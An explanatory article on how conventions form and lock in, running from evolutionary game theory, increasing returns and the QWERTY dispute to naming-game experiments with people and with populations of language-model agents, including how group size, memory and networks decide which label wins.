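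The selected convention can also depend on agents' attitude to risk, which affects the threshold between the two conventions in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026). Attitude to risk would change nothing in the letter game, because both letters expose an agent to the same two payoffs. According to *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, the number of players can also affect which convention is selected when agents meet random partners instead of earning an average payoff against everyone.

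A long-run prediction is of little use if a population takes too long to reach the predicted outcome. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concluded that history largely determines play in large populations where anyone can meet anyone. Change can be much faster if agents interact only with a few neighbours.

With the 24 agents in a ring, each plays against two neighbours on either side, and a match on M again has a payoff of 120. If three adjacent agents switch from Q to M by mistake, each has two of its four neighbours on M. That share is above the threshold of 0.47, so all three keep M. The agents just outside the cluster also have two neighbours on M, so they switch, and M spreads around the ring. At a 5% error rate, three adjacent agents err together about once in 350 rounds, while the 11 errors needed in the mixed group occur together about once in 150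 million rounds.

This speed-up favours the risk-dominant option. When payoffs are equal, an agent at the edge of a cluster is indifferent because it has as many neighbours using one letter as the other, so the edge drifts in either direction. Local contact therefore slows the first agreement in the naming game but can speed up a later move to a convention with higher payoffs.

### Increasing returns and the QWERTY keyboard

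W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models lock-in without repeated play or errors. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses once between two technologies, A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology becomes more valuable every time someone adopts it, which economists call increasing returns.

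Suppose newcomers choose between technologies A and B, are equally likely to prefer either, and value their preference as much as ten earlier adoptions. While neither technology is ten ahead, everyone follows their own taste, so the lead changes at random. Once either technology leads by ten, even people who prefer the other choose it, and its lead can only grow. Reaching that point takes 100 adopters on average. Each technology starts with an even chance, but one that gets five ahead has a 75% chance of winning. A technology is also more likely to win if its supporters have the stronger preference. If A's supporters value their preference at 20 adoptions and B's supporters value theirs at ten, A wins two times in three.

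Arthur also explained the role of early chance with a Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red and one white ball, and each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. The share of red eventually settles, but before the first draw every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If eight of the first ten draws are red, red has a 97% chance of ending in the majority. After 1,000 draws, the share typically moves by less than two more percentage points.

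The plain urn can settle at 60% red, which would not be a convention. To drive the population to one option, the feedback has to be stronger than proportional. For example, suppose each newcomer looks at three random earlier choices and copies the majority. When 60% of earlier choices are red, the next newcomer chooses red about 65% of the time, and over time the share of red heads towards 0% or 100%.

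The best-known case of supposed lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David traced it to typewriter makers of the 1870s, who wanted to stop the type bars from jamming. Typists learned the layout, offices bought the machines that typists knew, and new typists learned what the offices had. David argued that this kept QWERTY in place even after jamming had stopped being a problem and August Dvorak had patented a better layout in the 1930s. He cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

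Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis reexamined that evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy had measured progress differently for its two groups of typists, and that Dvorak, who stood to gain, may have been involved in the study. A better-controlled government study in 1956 had found no advantage for the Dvorak keyboard. Typists retrained on it took more than 25 days to match their old QWERTY speed, and then improved less with further practice than QWERTY typists given the same extra training. Liebowitz and Margolis concluded that nobody had shown QWERTY to be inferior.

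Their objection undermines the keyboard's use as proof that markets get stuck with bad standards, although twenty years later Weidenholzer described the layout as "widely regarded as inefficient", in an example taken from Mailath and colleagues. The objection is a much weaker argument against lock-in itself. Typists may find it hard to switch from QWERTY even if it is as good as any rival, and a rerun of the 1870s might have produced another layout. In a symmetric coordination game, a population can get locked into a convention even though no alternative is better.

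### What "hard to reverse" means

In the naming game, a closed population never leaves its consensus, because its agents have no way to bring back another word. Outsiders can still overturn that consensus. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated agents who always choose the option they have seen most often around them, so the old convention would last forever if left alone. They then added a minority who always used the other option and moved around the network. In many set-ups, this minority eventually converted everyone, so the researchers measured how long it took.

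In the models with errors, a population always leaves its convention eventually, but this may take longer than the population could realistically last. In Arthur's model, past adopters do not switch, so an outsider who wants to change the outcome has to pay future adopters to choose differently. If a natural preference is worth ten adoptions and A leads B by 30, a newcomer who prefers B needs compensation worth 20 adoptions to choose it, and each further adoption of A increases the compensation needed.

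Language-model agents resemble those in the naming game if they always repeat the only name in their memory. If they instead use a different name one time in twenty, the population can leave its convention, and the error calculation roughly estimates the wait, provided that agents respond to the majority and err independently. An operator who can rewrite every agent's instructions at once does not have to wait and pays only for the changeover. When the options are equally good, switching gains nothing, so lock-in does no harm until someone has a reason to prefer the other option.

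## Naming-game experiments with language models

The letter game adapts an experiment on people. Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, recruited players online, showed everyone in a group the same picture of a face, and had them name it in pairs. Each player had 20 seconds to type a name. If the names matched, both players earned 50 cents; otherwise, each lost 25 cents unless they had no earnings to lose. The players then saw each other's answers and moved on to new partners. They didn't know how many people were in the game, and nobody earned extra if the whole group agreed.

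### What people did

The groups differed in who could meet whom. In some, the players formed a ring and met only the two people on either side. In others, each player had four possible partners, drawn at random from the group. In the rest, anyone could meet anyone.

Players on a ring did well at first. In some groups, half of the pairs matched by round 4 (each player plays once per round on average). But different stretches of the ring had settled on different names, which blocked one another from spreading. After 25 rounds, the success rate was still no higher than 75%, and no more than 45% of a group used the same name. Players on the random networks did no better.

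The fully mixed groups started worse because players rarely met the same partner twice, so no local habits could form. Yet in groups of 24 and 48, over 60% of players used the same name by round 12, and all of them did by about round 22. A single group of 96 reached agreement in a similar number of rounds.

The players also behaved much like the agents in the minimal naming game, who can only use words still on their list. Centola and Baronchelli found that 95% of the names people typed followed this rule. When they simulated agents who followed the rules 95% of the time and answered at random otherwise, the groups behaved just like the standard model.

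These results concern whether a convention forms, but the experiment provides almost no evidence about which name becomes the convention. In most groups people could type anything, and they came up with more names than there were players. To rule out an advantage for some celebrity's name, the experimenters gave two groups of 24 a fixed list of ten popular girls' names, shuffled for each player. Only one of those groups was fully mixed, and one winner out of ten names can't show whether some names win more often than others.

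### Copies of a model in place of people

Simulated groups are easy to run many times. Flint Ashery and colleagues kept the random pairings and the two-to-one ratio of reward to penalty, and used four models: Anthropic's Claude-3.5-Sonnet and the 70B versions of Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. The usual set-up was the one described earlier, with 24 agents, ten letters and a memory of five rounds.

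They also quizzed the models on the rules, the past moves and the scores, to check that the answers weren't just noise. Accuracy was nearly always above 80%. The exception was Llama-2-70b-Chat, which was bad at counting how often a player had used a letter.

Groups of each of the four models agreed on a letter. Three of the models took about 15 population rounds (a unit proportional to group size), and Llama-2 took longer. With Llama-3-70B-Instruct, groups of 200 agents agreed after a similar number of population rounds, and groups that could choose from all 26 letters also agreed. These checks tested for agreement, and Flint and colleagues later studied how group size affects which convention wins.

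The minimal naming game, restricted to ten names and averaged over 10,000 runs, produces much the same rise in success rate as the agents do. This similarity is good evidence that the model describes how agreement spreads, but it provides little evidence that the agents treat the letters alike, because the success rate counts a match on any letter equally.

### Which letter wins

The naming game predicts that if the ten letters are equivalent, each will win about one run in ten. Instead, some letters won much more often than others, although no letter won every time, and the favourites differed from model to model.

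It is harder to say how uneven the odds are. Flint Ashery and colleagues ran the ten-letter game 40 times with each of the two Llama 3 models, 27 times with Claude and 20 times with Llama-2. Even if all ten letters were equally likely to win, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that at least one letter would win five or more of 20 runs. A lopsided set of 20 results therefore isn't strong evidence of uneven odds on its own.

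The outcome was much less uncertain when agents chose from all 26 letters. Llama-3-70B-Instruct agents with an empty memory overwhelmingly named A, and in a set of 20 runs, every group settled on A. This is a simple case of Schelling's effect, in which everybody picks the same option because it stands out to all of them. Testing a single agent's first choice would have predicted the winner.

For the ten-letter list, which left out A, agents' first choices poorly predicted which letter would become the convention. Llama-2 and Claude agents showed no significant preference in their first choices, while the two Llama 3 models did. But in every model, certain letters were more likely to become the convention, including some that an agent with no memory of earlier rounds was less likely to name.

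The two-letter version, with Q and M, makes the comparison easier. The last column gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven, in either direction.

| Model | M among first choices | Runs won by M and by Q | Probability with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 48.7% | 40–0 | 1 in 550 billion |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 50.8% | 40–0 | 1 in 550 billion |
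| Llama-2-70b-Chat | 50.1% | 36–4 | 1 in 5 million |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 50.2% | 26–14 | 8% |

First choices are no guide at all here. Llama-3-70B-Instruct agents started out naming Q slightly more often than M, and M won every run.

The Claude result is much weaker than the others. It is compatible with M winning about 50% to 78% of the time in the long run, so the two letters might be equally likely to win. Results for Llama-3-70B-Instruct with other pairs of names also varied in strength. X beat Y in all 40 runs, and Alice beat Bob in all 40, but F beat J by only 24 to 16. Flint Ashery and colleagues count that last result as a collective bias too, but 40 flips of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly 27% of the time, so the data don't support their claim for this pair.

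(In all four pairs the more frequent winner comes earlier in the alphabet, as A does in the full list. Four pairs would line up like that by chance one time in 16, so it may well be a coincidence.)

To check that the bias did not depend on familiar labels, the researchers also tried pairs of random six-character strings. They kept only pairs for which an agent's first choice was within about a percentage point of a 50/50 split. Groups of Llama-3-70B-Instruct agents still favoured one string over the other.

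### How a neutral start becomes a tilt

Flint Ashery and colleagues tracked a Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct agent's choices between the letters Q and M over its first three rounds. The choice in round 1 was nearly even, as described above.

By round 2 the agent has one of four memories, all about equally common. It repeats its letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switches to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time after a miss. Averaged over the four memories, M's share is 48.7%, again close to even.

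The earlier symmetry test found a slight lean towards Q after a miss, which the average does not show. Q then loses every run, and the researchers note that a forecast based on this round would predict the wrong letter.

The larger tilt comes in round 3, when eight memories are common. They form four mirror-image pairs. In each round below, the agent's own letter is listed first.

| Last two rounds | Chance of M | Chance of Q after the mirror image |
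|---|---|---|
| M against Q, then Q against M | 0.848 | 0.451 |
| Q against Q, then Q against M | 0.936 | 0.841 |
| Q against M, then M against M | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| M against M, then M against M | 0.999 | 0.989 |

For a symmetric agent, the numbers within each row would be equal. The chance of M is higher in all four rows, and the gap is by far the widest in the first, which contains the two crossed misses from the earlier symmetry test.

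One likely reason is that each letter appears exactly twice in this memory. Because the counts are tied, any preference the agent has between the labels can have more influence on its choice.

Over the eight memories, M's chance averages 0.563. A symmetric agent would average exactly one half, and the pair in the first row accounts for nearly four fifths of the difference. (Weighting the memories by how often they arise changes the average only slightly.)

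Matches magnify this modest lean toward M. Two agents who each name M with probability 0.563 will match on M about 32% of the time and on Q about 19%. Since an agent nearly always repeats a letter that has just worked, more agents go on to repeat M than Q. Their later partners then see M more often, and its lead grows.

The final row shows another, slower effect. The agent drops Q about 1.1% of the time after two matches on Q, but drops M only about 0.1% of the time after two matches on M. The previous section's calculation of lopsided errors assumed that slips were five times as common in one direction as in the other. Here the ratio is roughly ten, although rates this low are hard to measure precisely.

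A tilt toward one string can arise without instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Flint Ashery and colleagues measured the same kind of table for the plain Llama-3.1-70B model, using two random strings. The model's first choice was split almost evenly between them, but by round 2 one string had a 63% share. But the model also coordinated poorly. After a match on the less favoured string, it chose that string again only 47% of the time, so its table doesn't show a working convention with a bias added.

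### Bias in the agents or between them

Quadir announced the study for City St George's, University of London, and quoted Baronchelli as saying that bias can "emerge between agents". Critics suspected that the models already knew the game from their training texts. The researchers answered them in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), which describes a bias that appears "even when individual agents were initially unbiased".

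If "initially" limits individual bias to preferences an agent has before it meets any other agent, the statement is right for Q and M, as far as the tests show. But every number in the table above describes one agent. An experimenter could write the memory by hand, show it to a single copy of the model a few thousand times, and get the same 0.848 and 0.451 without a group. The group determines how often each memory comes up and feeds the answers back into other agents' memories.

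*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) uses the lookup tables that Flint and colleagues extracted from four models to simulate whole populations. If the tables are accurate, an observer can calculate a group's bias from its members, but that bias need not appear in the members' first choices.

This also affects the claim of symmetry breaking, which Flint Ashery and colleagues support with the course of a single run, in which several letters stay nearly level until one suddenly takes over. As with the cooled magnet, a single run can't show whether the symmetry breaking is spontaneous or explicit. That can be determined from the winners over many runs, which in the researchers' data indicate spontaneous breaking in some cases and explicit breaking in others.

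For Llama-3.1 with Q and M, the symmetry breaking is explicit. Groups of these agents drift from full agreement on Q to M even without outside influence, as a magnet reverses when the opposing field is strong enough to eliminate its old state. Llama-2 is a mixed case because the bias is clear, but Q still won four times, so chance also affected the outcome. For Claude with Q and M, and for Llama-3 with F and J, the counts are compatible with equal odds, and therefore with spontaneous symmetry breaking, but also with a moderate bias.

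The answer can change with the labels, even when the model, payoffs and prompt stay the same. Llama-3-70B-Instruct is close to even between F and J but completely one-sided between X and Y. Nobody could predict this difference from the payoffs alone.

More runs would give more precise estimates in the close cases. Even if one letter wins all 40 runs, the other's true chance of winning could be as high as about 9%. Reliably distinguishing a 60% chance of winning from an even chance takes about 200 runs.

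### An adviser to Player 1

The prompt doesn't address the model as a player, although the program treats the model's answer as a move. This is odd for a study of how agents coordinate. Flint Ashery and colleagues describe the model as an outside observer who forecasts the next round, but the prompt's wording, which value Player 1 "should pick", is closer to a request for advice.

The prompt also describes a single partner for all 100 rounds, while the simulation keeps changing the partner. An agent with a full memory may therefore see the moves of five different agents attributed to Player 2. This could matter for the memory that accounts for most of the bias. After two crossed misses with the same partner, it is unclear whether an agent should switch again, because if both switch, they miss a third time. With a new partner each round, this problem mostly disappears. The researchers also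 tried a prompt written as a story and one written as bullet points, and found biased agreement with both, but both still described a game between Player 1 and Player 2.

*Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* used a more direct prompt. It told Gemini 2.0 Flash that it was an agent in the game and that each round would pair it with another agent. The payoffs were the same, there were again ten letters, and first choices were close to even in 2,000 trials. Groups of 16 agents still learned to coordinate. On the less clustered networks, agents with a memory of two rounds matched 99.6% of the time by the end, so convention-like behaviour doesn't depend on the adviser prompt. (The experiment changed the model and the network too, so it can't isolate what the wording does to the choice of letter.)

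Lengthening the agents' memory to ten rounds lowered the success rate on those same networks to 85.2%, probably because old and conflicting rounds stayed in view. More rival letters survived in the more clustered networks, much as they had in the rings of human players. Of the two learning rules tested, one that picks whatever letter partners have recently named most often fit the agents' choices better than one based on which letters had earned the agent the most points.

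### Identical agents and a fixed temperature

Every group in the letter game consisted of copies of one model, so all 24 agents shared any bias that one had. In a mixed group, biases might cancel out, or one model's bias might prevail.

To test how far models differ, the Gemini study showed two other models 240 memories from early in its runs, when the agents were still far from agreement. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini in 95.4% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 94.2%. This suggests that the models share a rule for responding to a history. But the Llama-3.1 table shows how much can depend on a few memories where the rule gives no clear answer, and the roughly 5% of cases where the models disagreed could easily include such memories.

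*Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) ran mixed-model naming games across seven model families and found that the stronger model's convention takes over. It attributes this to language models' tendency to repeat whatever appears most often in their memory, which is stronger in larger models. An agent with a stronger tendency changes its partners' memories more than they change its own. To predict a mixed population's convention, an observer would therefore need to know which model has the strongest tendency, as well as which letter each model favours.

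The letter game also used a single sampling temperature, 0.5. De Nobili and colleagues varied the temperature in a different naming game, where the program picks the speaker's word and the language model, as the listener, only answers yes or no. After a yes, both agents drop all their other words. The listener can therefore make a mistake by rejecting a word it already has, or by accepting one it has never heard and losing its own list.

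Among 150 agents, a higher temperature slowed agreement for Llama 3.1 8B, which began accepting unknown words. It made little difference for Mistral 7B and sped up agreement for Phi-3 14B. At a temperature of 0.05, the Phi-3 agents rejected about a quarter of the words they already had, accumulated as many as 34 words each, and had not agreed on one after 175,000 steps. At a temperature of 2.0, they rejected 70% of known words, but their lists stayed short and shrank to about one word each within roughly 10,000 steps. Lowering the temperature to speed up agreement could therefore slow it down, depending on the model.

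## Population size and whether chance or bias picks the winner

Most of the letter-game results come from groups of 24 agents. In the magnet model, a bias that barely matters in a group of that size can decide nearly every run in a group of 10,000. A convention that looks random in a small experiment might therefore be predictable in a large deployment. Two lines of research have tested this on language models. In both, chance matters less as groups grow, but their results differ on whether the word that lone agents prefer wins.

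### How one sampled label breaks a tie

In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Hidenori Tanaka of Harvard University and NTT Research proposed a model called Quantized Simplex Gossip. Each agent holds a belief, which is a list of probabilities for the available labels. At each step, the simulation draws a speaker and a listener at random. The speaker sends a message, y, and the listener moves its belief, x, part of the way towards it:

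x_new = (1 − α)x + αy.

The adaptation rate, α, sets how far the listener's belief moves toward the message. At α = 1, the listener adopts the message outright. The speaker's belief does not change.

Suppose every agent starts at 50% for Q and 50% for M, and each speaker sends a single word sampled from its belief. If that word is M, the message is 100% M, and with α = 0.2 the listener's belief in M rises to 60%. That listener is then more likely to say M when it speaks. If speakers sent their whole belief instead, each listener would receive the same 50/50 split it already holds, and the tie would last forever.

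Tanaka measures agreement by U, the sum of the squares of the population's average beliefs. With two labels, U is 1/2 at an even split and 1 at full agreement. The first message moves the average belief in M up or down by α/(2N). The two directions are equally likely, but either one raises U by

2 × (α/(2N))² = α²/(2N²).

With K labels, the average increase is (α²/N²)(1 − 1/K). If the speaker draws and sends b labels instead of one, the random variation partly averages out and the average increase is divided by b.

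In Tanaka's model, agents copy in proportion, so if 60% of messages are M, beliefs move towards 60% M and no further. In a magnet, by contrast, a majority grows because each atom over-responds to it. The average belief in Tanaka's model therefore has no tendency to rise or fall, and the population reaches agreement only through the accumulation of random steps. Tanaka calls this memetic drift, after genetic drift, in which a gene variant can spread through a population by luck. At α = 1, a label's chance of winning equals its average share of belief at the start.

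### When a small bias takes over

Now let each speaker lean slightly towards M. If its belief in M is p, the odds that it says M are p/(1 − p) multiplied by e^h, where h is the strength of the lean. With h = 0.01, a speaker with p = 0.5 says M 50.25% of the time.

To find how often M wins, treat all agents as sharing the same belief p. Over one population round, which is N messages, the lean raises p by αhp(1 − p) on average, and the random draws add a variance of (α²/(bN))p(1 − p). Let π(p) be the chance that M wins from p. As p moves about, this chance must stay the same on average, which requires

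αhπ′ + (α²/(2bN))π″ = 0,

once the common factor p(1 − p) cancels. With π(0) = 0 and π(1) = 1, the solution from an even start is

P(M wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−bNh/α)).

The exponent reaches 1 when N = α/(b|h|), which is roughly the population size at which selection starts to outweigh drift. For h = 0.01, α = 0.2 and one label per message, that size is 20 agents. With these values, M wins 60% of runs with 8 agents, 77% with 24, and all but about one in 22,000 with 200.

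A higher α moves the crossover to larger groups because each random message has more effect. Longer messages move it to smaller groups. With four labels per message, the crossover in this example falls to five agents.

The formula overstates the effect of the bias because it treats agents as sharing one belief, which they do not. An agent that is certain of Q will say Q whatever its lean. Allowing for the spread of beliefs shrinks the exponent by a factor of about 1 − α for one-label messages, which lowers the figure for 24 agents from 0.77 to 0.72. The overstatement is much larger at α = 1, because every agent becomes certain after listening once. A lean in the speaker's choice then has almost no effect in a population of any size.

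Pavlova and Tanaka (2026), in *Flag Game*, put the bias in the listener instead, which avoids this difficulty. In the simplest case of their model, each agent holds a single label, and a listener is e^h times as likely to accept M as to accept Q. Whatever the current count, the next change is e^h times as likely to add a supporter of M as to remove one. This is the gambler's ruin problem, in which a player with a slight edge bets one coin at a time until one player has them all. From an even start, M wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−hN/2)). The crossover size still scales as 1/h, with a different constant.

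Tanaka ran the game with GPT-4o agents that chose between the words Dog and Cat and earned no points for matching. Either word could win in groups of 8, but Cat won consistently in groups of 800. The bias towards Cat came from GPT-4o, and Tanaka did not set its strength. The runs therefore support a crossover from chance to bias as groups grow, but they don't test whether the group size at which it happens depends on h as the formula predicts.

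The more detailed tests used GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, three invented five-letter labels, and groups of N agents, with N from 2 to 32. Each agent remembered the last ten labels it had heard. The early rise in U shrank roughly as 1/N², as the model predicts. The number of messages needed to reach U = 0.9 grew roughly as N², so the number of population rounds grew roughly in proportion to N. For each language model, a single value of α fit the curves well at all group sizes. In tests where groups of four GPT-4o agents sent b labels per message, with b from one to four, the early rise shrank roughly as 1/b.

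There were only five runs at each group size, and each lasted 30 population rounds. The reported times come only from runs that finished above the threshold, so they leave out the slowest ones, which would matter most in the larger groups. These tests also concern how fast agreement forms, and say little about which label wins. (*Memetic Drift in Multi-Agent LLMs*, a conference version of the same work, adds a prompt about municipal budget plans, with neutral codes as the labels.)

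### Measuring every response in advance

Tanaka's model assumes a learning rule. Flint and colleagues measured the responses instead and stored them in lookup tables. For each of the 1,365 possible memory states in the two-word letter game, they gave the model the usual prompt and read off its scores (logits) for the two words at the point where the answer goes. They ignored all other words and turned the two scores, w₁ and w₂, into probabilities:

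P(word 1) = e^(w₁/T) / (e^(w₁/T) + e^(w₂/T)).

Here T is the sampling temperature, which they set to 0.5. This squares the model's odds at a temperature of 1, so a 60/40 preference becomes 69/31.

Flint and colleagues checked such a table by giving Phi-4, a Microsoft model, each of the 64 full memories possible with a three-round limit and sampling 1,000 answers to each. Four of the 64 results differed from the table at the 5% significance level, and about three would do so by chance alone. Groups of live Phi-4 and Llama agents also chose each word about as often as the simulated groups, although each comparison used only 20 to 50 live runs.

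They built tables for Phi-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, using eleven word pairs from a benchmark on social stereotypes, including "her" and "his", "short" and "tall", and "straight" and "gay". The words serve only as labels in the game, but they have strong associations in ordinary text, so a bias towards one word in a pair is unsurprising. Quadir reports group sizes from two agents to a million.

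### Biases that grow, appear and reverse

Groups of 24 GPT-4o or Llama agents could strengthen a lone agent's initial preference, develop a preference where lone agents had none, or reverse the initial preference. Lone agents of both models favoured "Mexican" over "American" in their first choices, and groups favoured it more strongly. Lone agents showed no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups more often settled on "African". Lone agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups more often settled on "gay".

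Larger groups were more predictable. For GPT-4o with "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose as follows:

| Number of agents | Share of runs won by "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.599 |
| 10 | 0.720 |
| 100 | 0.981 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 |

(The October 2025 preprint gave 0.626 for three agents. The other figures have not changed.)

The population size at which the same word wins every run varies widely. Two Llama agents are enough for "short" and "tall", while QwQ groups choosing between "Black" and "White" still settle on different words in different runs at sizes approaching 10,000. Which word wins can also depend on the model. Given "her" and "his", QwQ and Phi-4 populations settle on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settle on "his", although lone agents of all four models have nearly the same preferences.

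Some biases that seem to come from nothing could be tiny existing ones that the group has amplified. Flint and colleagues call an agent neutral if its first choice is very close to 50/50, and a lean of half a percentage point passes their test. In Tanaka's model, that lean corresponds to h = 0.02. With α = 0.2, the formula predicts that the favoured word will win 92% of runs in a group of 24.

Amplifying a lean can't explain reversals, because it never changes the lean's direction. Reversals are also the clearest evidence against treating bias as a constant field. In the magnet model and in Tanaka's, an agent that starts out leaning towards M always leans towards M, so M is always the more likely winner. The same is true of the minimal naming game with a fixed bias, which Flint and colleagues found produces amplification but neither of the other two effects. In the measured tables, by contrast,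 an agent's lean changes with its memory.

A simple invented rule shows how this can reverse a preference. Let an agent with an empty memory name A 65% of the time. After a match it repeats the word, and after a miss it names A only 40% of the time, with no memory of anything earlier. If a share a of a large population names A in one round, then a fraction a² match on A and a fraction 2a(1 − a) miss. The share naming A in the next round is

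a² + 0.4 × 2a(1 − a) = a − 0.2a(1 − a).

This is always less than a, unless a is 0 or 1. A's share falls from 65% to 60%, 56%, 51% and 46% in the first four rounds, and B eventually takes over completely.

The same agents favour B in large populations but A when only two of them play each other. A pair matches on A in the first round 42% of the time and on B 12% of the time, and either match is permanent. Pairs that miss continue until they match, usually on B. Overall, A wins 56% of the time.

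Something similar could explain why Llama populations switch from "straight" to "gay" only when they have at least six agents. Flint and colleagues found that in small groups, an early lead quickly spreads to everyone, so the outcome depends largely on the agents' first choices. Larger groups take longer to agree, so their agents spend more time responding to mixed memories, and they may lean differently when they do.

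### Why a large population has only one winner

To describe very large populations, Flint and colleagues follow the fraction of agents in each memory state. Let x_k be the fraction in state k, and let P_k(i, j) be the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after playing an agent in state j. Then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

One unit of time is one game per agent on average. The first term removes agents from state k when they play, since each game adds a new round to their memory. The double sum adds the agents that arrive in state k, counting every possible pairing. (An agent that plays and stays in the same state appears in both terms.)

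The probabilities P_k follow from the table. Suppose an agent in state i names M with probability q_i and its partner names M with probability q_j. The agent then adds "I named M, my partner named M" to its memory with probability q_i q_j, and "I named M, my partner named Q" with probability q_i(1 − q_j). If its memory is full, the agent also drops the oldest round.

This equation has no random term, and every population starts with all memories empty, so an infinite population always follows the same path to the same end. A finite population deviates randomly from that path, but the deviations shrink as the population grows, and above some size it almost always reaches the same end. An observer who has the table can therefore predict the winner for a large population by solving the equation once, even if the winner is a word that lone agents avoid.

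A fixed point is a mix of memory states that does not change. It is stable if small disturbances die out and unstable if they grow. Full agreement on a word is a fixed point if an agent whose memory contains only that word always repeats it. In the invented example, if 1% of agents name B when everyone else is on A, about 1.2% name B in the next round, so agreement on A is unstable. If 1% name A when everyone else is on B, about 0.8% name A in the next round, so agreement on B is stable.

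For the measured tables, the corresponding rate is the largest eigenvalue of the equation near the fixed point, and disturbances shrink if it is negative. Flint and colleagues give +0.255 for Llama populations that agree on "straight", so a small amount of dissent would double after about three games per agent. For agreement on "gay" the value is −0.060, so dissent would halve after about twelve games per agent. Agreement on "gay" is therefore the population's only stable convention.

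GPT-4o populations also end up on "gay", but for a different reason. Both conventions are stable, with eigenvalues of −0.279 for "straight" and −0.818 for "gay". Each has a basin of attraction, the set of starting mixes from which a population moves to that convention. A population that starts with empty memories is in the basin of "gay", even though the agents' first choices favour "straight".

According to the published eigenvalues, both conventions are stable in 32 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, including "her" and "his" for all four models. A large population that begins with empty memories will reach only one of the two conventions, but it could remain on the other if it started there. In these cases, the winner depends on both the initial state and the agents' biases.

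The eigenvalues don't fully predict which conventions a population will keep, however. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* started fully mixed Llama populations in full agreement on "short". The populations left that agreement without any outside pressure, although its published eigenvalue is negative, possibly because Llama sometimes names "tall" even when its memory contains only "short". Full agreement would then not be a fixed point, and its eigenvalue would be of little use in predicting whether the agreement lasts.

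### Populations that do not agree

With two of the Llama word pairs, small populations reach agreement by chance, but populations above a certain size do not. For "less" and "more", agreement on either word is unstable, so a large population moves away from both conventions and stays mixed. For "old" and "young", one convention is unstable and the other is borderline, with an eigenvalue of almost exactly zero.

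The opposite happens when QwQ agents choose between "husband" and "wife". Large populations always agree, but a few small ones do not. The convention that large populations reach is stable, while the other is only borderline stable, so a small population that chance pushes towards the other word may never fully settle.

These results assume that any agent can meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* ran the same tables on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. In one type of network, each agent had four fixed, randomly chosen neighbours. Llama populations on this network agreed on "old" or "young" in every run at every size, whereas fully mixed populations of those sizes never did. When the simulation reshuffled the neighbours before each game, agreement disappeared. Nothing else had changed, so repeated meetings between the same agents must matter.

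The network can change which word wins. With "she" and "he", "she" won 95% of runs among 1,000 fully mixed GPT-4o agents, and all runs in larger populations. When each agent had only four neighbours, "he" won 71% of runs among 1,000 agents, 95% among 10,000 and 100% among 100,000. Chance can't explain this reversal, since it becomes stronger as the population grows. A similar reversal happened with "tall" and "short". In the other 40 combinations that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. A forecast based on a fully mixed population usually predicts the right winner, but an experimenter can't tell from the agents alone whether a particular pair is an exception.

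Larger groups can also stay divided if some agents have their own reasons not to switch. Pavlova and Tanaka showed each GPT-4o agent a small part of a hidden national flag and let the agents exchange guesses about the country. As groups grew, unanimous wrong answers became rarer, but lasting splits between the right country and one with a similar flag became more common. In their model, some agents see a part of the flag that fixes their answer. If 16% of agents are fixed on the wrong country, a group of 4 has about an even chance of containing at least one of them, and a group of 64 almost certainly does. This task has a correct answer, so it isn't a symmetric coordination game, but a convention could face the same obstacle if some agents' instructions fixed their choice.

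### Why the crossover follows two different laws

Even when a bias always points the same way, the models differ in how large a group must be for the bias to decide the outcome. Halving the bias strength h doubles this crossover size in Tanaka's model but quadruples it in the magnet model, where it scales as 1/h².

The difference comes from how long the agents take to agree. When they copy in proportion, agreement takes on the order of N/α² population rounds. The bias moves the average belief by roughly αh per round, which adds up to about hN/α over the whole run. The bias decides the outcome when this total reaches about 1, so the N required is proportional to 1/h.

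In the magnet model, an early lead soon grows faster than chance can undo it, so the outcome is largely settled within a few rounds, regardless of group size. In that time, the bias has to outweigh random effects of about 1/√N, so the necessary N is proportional to 1/h². (As Pavlova and Tanaka note, random effects also shrink as 1/√N over a fixed period when agents simply copy.)

Tanaka's model can follow either law. Suppose speakers sharpen their beliefs before drawing a label, by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. A sampling temperature below 1 does the same thing to a model's answers. Let g = 1/T − 1. Tanaka shows that a small imbalance then grows at the rate αg, as in a magnet above its threshold. Repeating the magnet calculation for this case gives approximately

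P(M wins) ≈ Φ( h√( bN / (2αg) ) ),

where Φ is again the normal distribution function. The table compares the two cases for h = 0.01, α = 0.2 and one label per message.

| Number of agents | Proportional copying (T = 1) | Sharpened choices (T = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| 200 | over 0.999 | 0.59 |
| 4,000 | nearly 1 | 0.84 |
| 20,000 | nearly 1 | 0.99 |

Sharpening makes agents agree faster, but it also makes early luck far more important. The 1/h law holds only if g is smaller than about h. With h = 0.01, the temperature must be within about 1% of 1, unless something else about the agents offsets the sharpening. Proportional copying is thus a special case. De Marzo and colleagues measured S-shaped curves in most of their models, which suggests that language-model agents often over-respond to majorities.

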